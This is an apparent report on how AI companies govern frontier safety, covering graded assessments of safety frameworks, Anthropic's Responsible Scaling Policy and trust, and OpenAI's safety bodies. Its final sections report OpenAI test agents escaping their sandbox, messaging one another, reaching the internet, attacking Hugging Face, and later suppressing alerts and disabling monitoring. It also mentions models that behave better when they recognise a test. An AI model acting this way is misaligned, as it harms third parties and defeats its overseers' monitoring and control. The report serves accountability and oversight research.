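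METR's comparison is the simplest of the systematic assessments. It lists nine elements that a framework might contain and records which companies include each one. Nine of the 12 frameworks have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. All 12 get credit for "accountability", but very little is required to earn it. The passage METR quotes for Google DeepMind under that heading is about sharing information with governments and other outside organisations, and does not mention anyone inside the company.

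*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a more demanding method before most of the frameworks existed. Graders would judge each framework on seven criteria, using 21 more concrete indicators, and give marks from A to F. The rubric was meant to let governments, academics and campaigners compare companies, and to encourage a "race to the top".

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, went into the most detail. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored all 12 frameworks on each. A score of zero means the company does not mention the practice, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others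 checked all the scores for consistency.

The median governance score was 20 per cent. Anthropic came first with 49, followed by G42 with 38 and OpenAI with 35. Google DeepMind scored 12, below Meta and xAI, and Cohere came last with 7. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high score warrants some caution.

The details fit the table above. Frameworks did best on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent. They did much worse on anyone who might challenge that decision:

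- Eight of the 12 scored zero for an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic scored above 25 per cent.
- Only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers.
- Seven scored zero for internal audit, and the best, Microsoft, scored 50 per cent.
- Only OpenAI and Naver scored well for a board committee that oversees risk.

Ways to fill these gaps already exist. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all the best governance scores would get 75 per cent in that category, which is 55 points above the median and the largest such difference in the study. Matching all the best scores in risk analysis would give a company only 39 per cent. The researchers suggest that developers may still have to invent good ways of measuring AI risk, but could already appoint risk officers and set up audit teams as banks do.

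Their scores also allow a rough check on the pledge. The nine companies that first published after Seoul have a median governance score of 18 per cent, while the three earlier publishers scored 49, 35 and 12. The newcomers mostly wrote less about governance than Anthropic and OpenAI had, even though the Seoul commitments covered governance and they had two good examples to follow. Some were building less powerful models and may have seen less need for it.

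The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, assesses more than the frameworks. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. For governance and accountability, which here means company structure and whistleblower protection, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, while xAI, Mistral and Zhipu failed. All seven had signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, which had not, got a D−, a higher grade than three of the signatories.

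The two assessments rank Google and xAI differently because they measured different things. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's text a slightly higher governance score than Google's, while the index put Google well ahead. xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, but the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. This is a clear case of decoupling that could not have been found by reading the policy.

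The index also gave slightly better marks to Alibaba and Zhipu, which had no framework but did have dedicated safety teams. Both had signed a separate set of Chinese commitments, which call for each company to designate a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams. This is more specific than Commitment VI. It is unclear whether the teams came before or after the Chinese pledge, but they show that a company can have a safety structure without a framework document.

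The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, but did not grade them. It cautioned that there is still little evidence on how well such measures work in practice.

### Is a published framework worth having?

Supporters say that even a thin framework gives outsiders something to check. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK press release that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. His prediction has partly come true. Google published two versions of its framework, which allowed researchers to show that the names of three councils had disappeared. Researchers could also compare a real model with thresholds that xAI had dropped, because the company had published them in a draft.

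When Anthropic publicly commits to a named safety officer, or G42 to an annual external audit, competitors also find it harder to argue that such measures are impractical. And if a law later requires companies to follow their own frameworks, as California's now does, a company can be fined for breaking what began as a voluntary promise.

Like the White House scores, these assessments are open to the objection that they check a company's documents rather than its practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a developer with strong controls and a short framework from one with an impressive framework that it doesn't follow. They also assessed only whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good.

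According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported this finding. Some of the new versions let a company consider what its competitors are doing, an exception that Commitment IV does not contain. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic published a long explanation, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that Google DeepMind and xAI made in 2025.

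The objection is strongest on resources. Commitment VI promised "sufficient" resources, the part of the promise that would best show whether a governance role could function in practice. None of the governance passages that METR quotes from the 12 frameworks includes a budget or staff numbers. Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, relying on Anthropic's own account for its framework, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

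## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, which followed much the same model. It wrote the policy alone, and no other company signed it. Unlike the Seoul text, the policy assigned duties to specific people: a Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board of directors and a group of outside trustees. This makes it easier to check what they did afterwards than it is with most pledges.

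GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each one required, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic originally promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach the next level and the protections were not ready. For example, a model that could seriously help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 protections, which include filters against such requests and stronger security against model theft.

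Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set out the safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Set separate thresholds for different dangerous abilities, and required written reports on abilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research |
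| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the protection required against theft by insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause, and introduced risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | Latest on 8 July 2026 | Revised some thresholds and the review of risk reports |

### From a test result to a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the most detail on how testing led to a decision. Staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. If it was, they tested it for each dangerous ability and wrote up the results in a capability report. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided together whether the model was safely below the thresholds.

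If staff could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, they had to put the stricter protections in place and write a second report showing that these worked. The same two people judged that report. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trustees, but did not need either body's approval.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority than most safety executives at AI companies. Under version 2.2, the officer approved decisions on training and release, checked major contracts against the policy, made sure the work had enough resources, and settled disputes about what the policy meant.

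The weakness is that the officer has also helped to lead the research that produced the models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Both were senior enough to stop a release, but in the terms of the three lines model, they came from the first line to do a second-line job.

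### Reporting and admitting breaches

Staff can anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about a possible breach of the policy. Version 2.2 also called for protection against retaliation and a way to take complaints about the officer to a board member. The officer had to update the board on serious cases and overall trends. Anthropic (2026) now publishes the detailed rules as a separate document on its policy page, so outsiders can at least read what staff are entitled to.

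When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it also admitted several breaches during the first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed little risk.

Someone must have compared Anthropic's conduct with the policy closely enough to notice a three-day delay, which is some evidence of a working structure. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a badly run test can make a dangerous model look safe. But Anthropic risked little by admitting these lapses. It did so after releasing the models, alongside a new version of the policy that gave it more flexibility, and the admissions do not show how it would treat a serious breach discovered in the week of a launch.

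### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had applied that level to a model. It could not rule out that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, as it had been able to do for earlier models. The policy required the stricter protections in that case, even though Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold.

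Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers about such weapons. It also tightened its security, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model, so that a thief would need longer to copy it. These measures use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from biologists. Anthropic (2026) argues that the policy gave it a reason to develop them.

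This is the best evidence that the policy changed a decision. Anthropic had written the rule in advance, a test result triggered it, and customers got a different product as a result. The company might have added filters anyway, since a chatbot that helped a terrorist would be a commercial disaster. The policy more plausibly explains why the filters were ready on the day of release, and why Anthropic used them even though the test result was uncertain.

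Events in the same month also support the critics. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect eight days before the release. Its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee whose work gives them access to the systems that run the models. Such people are much harder to stop than outside criminals, so there is a case for requiring that protection only at a higher level. But Anthropic made the change just before it first had to meet the standard. The policy required the board to approve the amendment, so the board agreed to lower a standard it was supposed to uphold.

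### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's summary of version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise in general form.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. Acting alone, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of dated goals. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. *Time* magazine reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy therefore does not require Anthropic to delay if it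 is level with its rivals or behind them.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped in 2023, so months could pass without anyone being able to show that a model was either safe or dangerous. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the protections needed at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic also argued that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on. Kaplan, the officer responsible for the policy, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone.

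Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, defended the change in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that it was a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a firmer promise.

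Anthropic's summary had encouraged that impression. The promise was in the first sentence, but the warning about competitors was in a footnote of version 2.2. People who joined the company, or argued against regulating it, because of the promise had read the document as readers normally would.

Critics, including the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, see the rewrite as a retreat. The timing supports them, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as its models were approaching the abilities the promise was written for. Such a promise requires no sacrifice while the models are weak, so the years in which Anthropic kept it were not much of a test.

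Anthropic's argument about competitors may still be right, but it would also have been right in 2023, when the company already had competitors and made the promise anyway. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic was more likely to have to keep the promise.

Version 2.2 allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes to the policy, and required the board to approve them after consulting the trustees. The right to propose removing the promise therefore belonged to the two people it constrained most.

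### Risk reports and outside reviews

Before version 3.0, a model that crossed a threshold triggered a specified set of protections. Risk reports are the main replacement for these fixed rules. In each report, Anthropic has to argue that the danger from its current models is acceptable, so more now depends on how sound that argument is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long and fairly candid example. In one part, Anthropic considers whether a model with hidden aims could do catastrophic damage, perhaps by sabotaging safety research from inside the company. It divides its answer into eight claims and gives rough likelihoods for many of the steps. For example, it judges it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe and pervasive misalignment, but it is less confident that its safeguards would contain a model with this problem. It also lists ways it could be wrong,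 including that models may recognise tests more often than it expects and behave better during them. Another section describes how the company reviews models before its own staff use them, which matters because a model can do harm inside a company long before its public release.

Outsiders have checked some of this work. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not accept all of the report's reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that METR had also questioned the method of the risk reports. METR has had staff working inside Anthropic since that month.

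External review is now part of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate rules on how the company selects reviewers, what access they get and what a review must contain. This goes further than the self-assessments in the early years of Responsible Care. A reviewer who finds a weak argument can publish an objection, but the company still makes the decision about the model.

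The August report also shows how quickly Anthropic changes its standards. Since the previous report, the company had changed two thresholds, one for models that could automate AI research and one for models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, along with its rules on redactions and on reviewing the reports. Each change may have been an improvement, since early thresholds were often crude. But the changes make it harder to tell whether the risk has grown between two reports, because readers first have to work out whether the company is still measuring the same thing.

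The roadmap is easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for bypassing its own filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It had only "moderate confidence" of meeting its target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had fixed the date and the comparison in advance, and most of the pledges in earlier sections specified less.

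### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The outside trustees make up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold Anthropic to its stated mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let them elect and remove some directors. According to Anthropic, the newest trustee is Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

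Anthropic created the shares when it closed a funding round in May 2023, four months before it published the first version of the policy. So the policy gave the Trust a role but did not create it. The founders wanted a check on commercial pressure before they made any pledge about scaling. This is a clear case of selection, because a company that was already building unusual governance also wrote the most detailed pledge.

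The Trust gained power in stages and was eventually to elect most of the board. By October 2026 it controlled four of the seven seats, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the four was vacant. The Trust had therefore elected only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot read the conditions under which shareholders might dissolve the Trust.

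Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 changed the balance of control again. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), states that the Trust will generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees will have their own class of shares, with votes on a few limited questions.

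After reading the full prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In that reading, the founders will run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust will take over only after they leave. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance in general than one for AI safety. Bernanke fits that description, as does Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic announced as one of the Trust's directors. Narasimhan does, however, have long experience of getting regulators to approve dangerous products, which few AI researchers have.

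The founders' majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It still requires an independent audit committee to oversee the accounts, whether or not the company has made an AI pledge, but no listing rule requires a board committee for safety.

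### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to improve the security around the model and its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

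Amodei announced a second measure as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a Reuters comparison of the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

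Critics thought both measures were too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called them a step in the right direction, but Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

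Still, Anthropic voluntarily gave up six weeks in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It did so less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and a month after Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that it would not slow down on its own.

It is less clear that the policy or its officers had anything to do with the delay. In announcing it, Amodei wrote "we recently decided" without naming the board, the Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer, though any of them may have taken part. By his account, the decision was also a proactive choice to demand a higher standard, rather than a response to a published threshold that the next model was about to cross.

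However, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* article, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before the share offering. If this led to the delay, the policy changed a far bigger decision than it had in May 2025. Amodei did not make that connection in his explanation.

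Neither measure was part of the policy when Amodei announced them. Version 3.4, which dates from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. Until then, the company can end the 14-day wait without amending the policy, and a future chief executive under pressure from shareholders might never start another.

In September, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Dave Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Even someone who trusts Amodei's judgement has reason to prefer a rule that does not depend on it.

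### Can the structure bind the company?

The policy has been somewhat binding on Anthropic between revisions. It led the company to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards when a result was uncertain, and to check whether it had run any tests late. California's law on frameworks now makes the policy more binding.

The policy does much less to constrain changes to itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer serves under the chief executive and helps propose changes. The board can refuse them, but its members also have to keep the company competitive. The Trust is the most independent, but version 2.2 gave it only a right to be consulted about changes. It could respond to a bad change by replacing directors, but that would take time, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees could then overrule the Trust.

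Anthropic does face some constraints on rewriting its policy. Google removed its pledge on weapons with a blog post, whereas Anthropic needs a vote of its board and publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous text. Employees who joined because of the old promise may object or leave. Amodei has written that candidates often choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that competitors take notice when they hear about it. If so, dropping such a practice should lose the company recruits. Anthropic nevertheless dropped its promise to pause.

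A stronger arrangement would let someone outside management veto changes that weaken the policy, or would delay such changes long enough that the company could not make them just before a launch. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. A three-month notice period would have forced the company to meet the old standard or hold the model back. The board or the trustees may have blocked a weaker draft in private, but the public archive contains only the amendments that passed.

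## OpenAI's safety promises and safety bodies

OpenAI divided its safety duties among research teams, an advisory group of staff and a committee of directors, whereas Anthropic put most of its duties into one policy. OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several of the teams. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked another company, which led to an unusual amount of public evidence about who inside OpenAI knew what.

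### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, shortly before signing the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Few AI pledges specify an amount of resources. The Seoul text, for example, only calls for "sufficient" ones.

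Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it received far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

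It is still hard to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because nobody had defined how to count the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power at the end, giving the team 1 or 2 per cent in the first year would have been consistent with that plan.

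The team also depended heavily on Sutskever, who, according to Kahn's sources, was the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. In November 2023 he and other directors voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage of chips then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start.

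Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work and would focus on rigorously testing the models it was developing. That summer Altman restated the promise as devoting at least 20 per cent of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This version is even harder to check, because many kinds of work can count as safety.

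Kahn's article also reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, or lose their shares in the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork. But the threat of losing their shares gave former staff a strong reason to keep quiet, and they are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether a company has kept a promise about its internal budget.

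### The Preparedness Framework and its advisory group

OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In the current version, from April 2025, a model with "high" ability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI must halt its development until adequate safeguards have been specified.

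The Safety Advisory Group applies these rules. Its members are senior staff whom the company's leaders appoint. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition that monitors OpenAI's governance, lists the group's duties as deciding which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who can reject it. A separate Preparedness team did much of the testing that the group relied on.

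In the three lines model, the advisory group belongs to the second line, but it reports to executives who also want to launch products.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, less than two weeks after the Superalignment team closed and one week after OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. Either event could explain the timing, because the company needed to answer Leike's criticism and had just promised to assign responsibility for managing severe risks.

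Altman was one of the committee's first members, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, when the committee became an independent body of the board with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

The committee has used that authority. In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit brought against Altman by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice formally requested delays. Other launches slipped because the committee asked for more data before its final review, and Kolter said that nobody had resisted.

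This is some of the best evidence of a working governance structure at any AI company, because the committee delayed model releases. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

| Body | Who sits on it | Can it stop a release? | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment team (2023–2024) | About 25 research staff | No | Company executives |
| Preparedness team (from 2023) | Staff who assess severe risks | No, but its results inform the decision | The head of safety |
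| Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff chosen by the company's leaders | No, it makes recommendations | The chief executive |
| Safety and Security Committee | Part-time directors | Yes | The board of OpenAI's non-profit |

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later set up and controlled a business to develop and sell its models. In December 2024 the company proposed turning that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. An update from Not For Private Gain points out that the proposal gave the non-profit a philanthropic role with no explicit connection to AI safety.

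The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities and could have challenged the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to, in return for a set of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
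- The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives its information on safety.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
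- The company must give the non-profit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides.

The non-profit must also notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority, so OpenAI can no longer weaken the committee without the state knowing. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

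The conditions set by the attorneys general mainly preserved a committee that OpenAI had created voluntarily and might otherwise have moved or abolished, since the memorandum describes the committee's right of approval as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general could impose conditions because OpenAI had started as a charity. An AI company that had always been an ordinary business would not have needed their agreement.

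Some critics doubted that the non-profit would use its powers. One of them, Weissman, called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony has since weakened that objection, although the two formal delays may have come before the agreement.

The committee may also lack the means to investigate, which is a more lasting problem. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Nine of the non-profit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and the two newest ran companies that were OpenAI customers. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two directors,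 including Kolter, serve only the non-profit. By early September, with less than two months left, OpenAI had not named the second director.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the non-profit, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd because the non-profit has a legal right to stop the company's releases. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and may only have meant that the company does the daily work.

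### Later closures and a second framework

The teams below the committee had no such legal protection. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Separate managers in existing teams now handled biological and hacking risks.

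OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders of this work all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The dispute is partly about what counts as a team, since nobody denies that several managers now share the work.

Under this arrangement, specialists who work alongside the engineers may notice problems sooner than a central team that only receives reports. But if a manager is responsible for both developing a model and judging its dangers, the first and second lines merge. Turnover adds to the difficulty. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure in July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead the Preparedness team, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

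In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian law and a European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework lacks the promise to stop development at the critical level, does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities, and applies mostly to released models. California can fine OpenAI for breaking it, but several stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework remain voluntary.

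### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved, which was an internal one, so the attack tested whether the company's safety bodies could control work that was not meant to lead to a launch.

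OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the documents that Not For Private Gain collected show several chances to intervene:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- **4–5 July:** the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team opened an incident and began closing the gaps it had found.
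- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests.
- **11 July:** agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers.
- **19–20 July:** a security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The people who had seen the agents' messages in May had therefore not passed on what those leaders needed to know. OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

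The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The warnings were in e-mails seen by the newspaper. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The two employees said that the company added no security measures. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues.

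The e-mails identified a weakness that contributed to the attack on another company, though they did not predict the attack. They also suggest that better communication would not have been enough. In OpenAI's account, leaders lacked information, whereas the *Times* reports that executives had a warning and put the schedule first. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* article, adds that, according to employees, Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. Altman was not deeply involved. No public evidence shows that the e-mails or the events of May and June reached the Safety and Security Committee.

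### The investigation and OpenAI's changes

On 21 July OpenAI announced a review of the incident, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). It also asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate independently. The two groups published 91 pages in August, focusing on how about 1,200 agents communicated and why about 700 of them joined the attack.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack, but not the warning signs of May and June, the advice to let the tests continue, or the days it took OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. The investigation is therefore useful for understanding the models, but much less useful for understanding the managers' decisions. The public account of those decisions comes mostly from OpenAI.

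OpenAI's response included isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and using much more computing power for monitoring. It also planned an alert system that would notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and expected them to pause the activity if they could not respond quickly enough. The pause rule matters for governance because it makes stopping a test the default, whereas in June staff had assumed they should continue. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its work from inside the company.

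These measures have not removed the problem. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### California's suit

Fifteen states demanded more information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the 2025 memorandum, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

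Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The article also reports an allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

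OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious.

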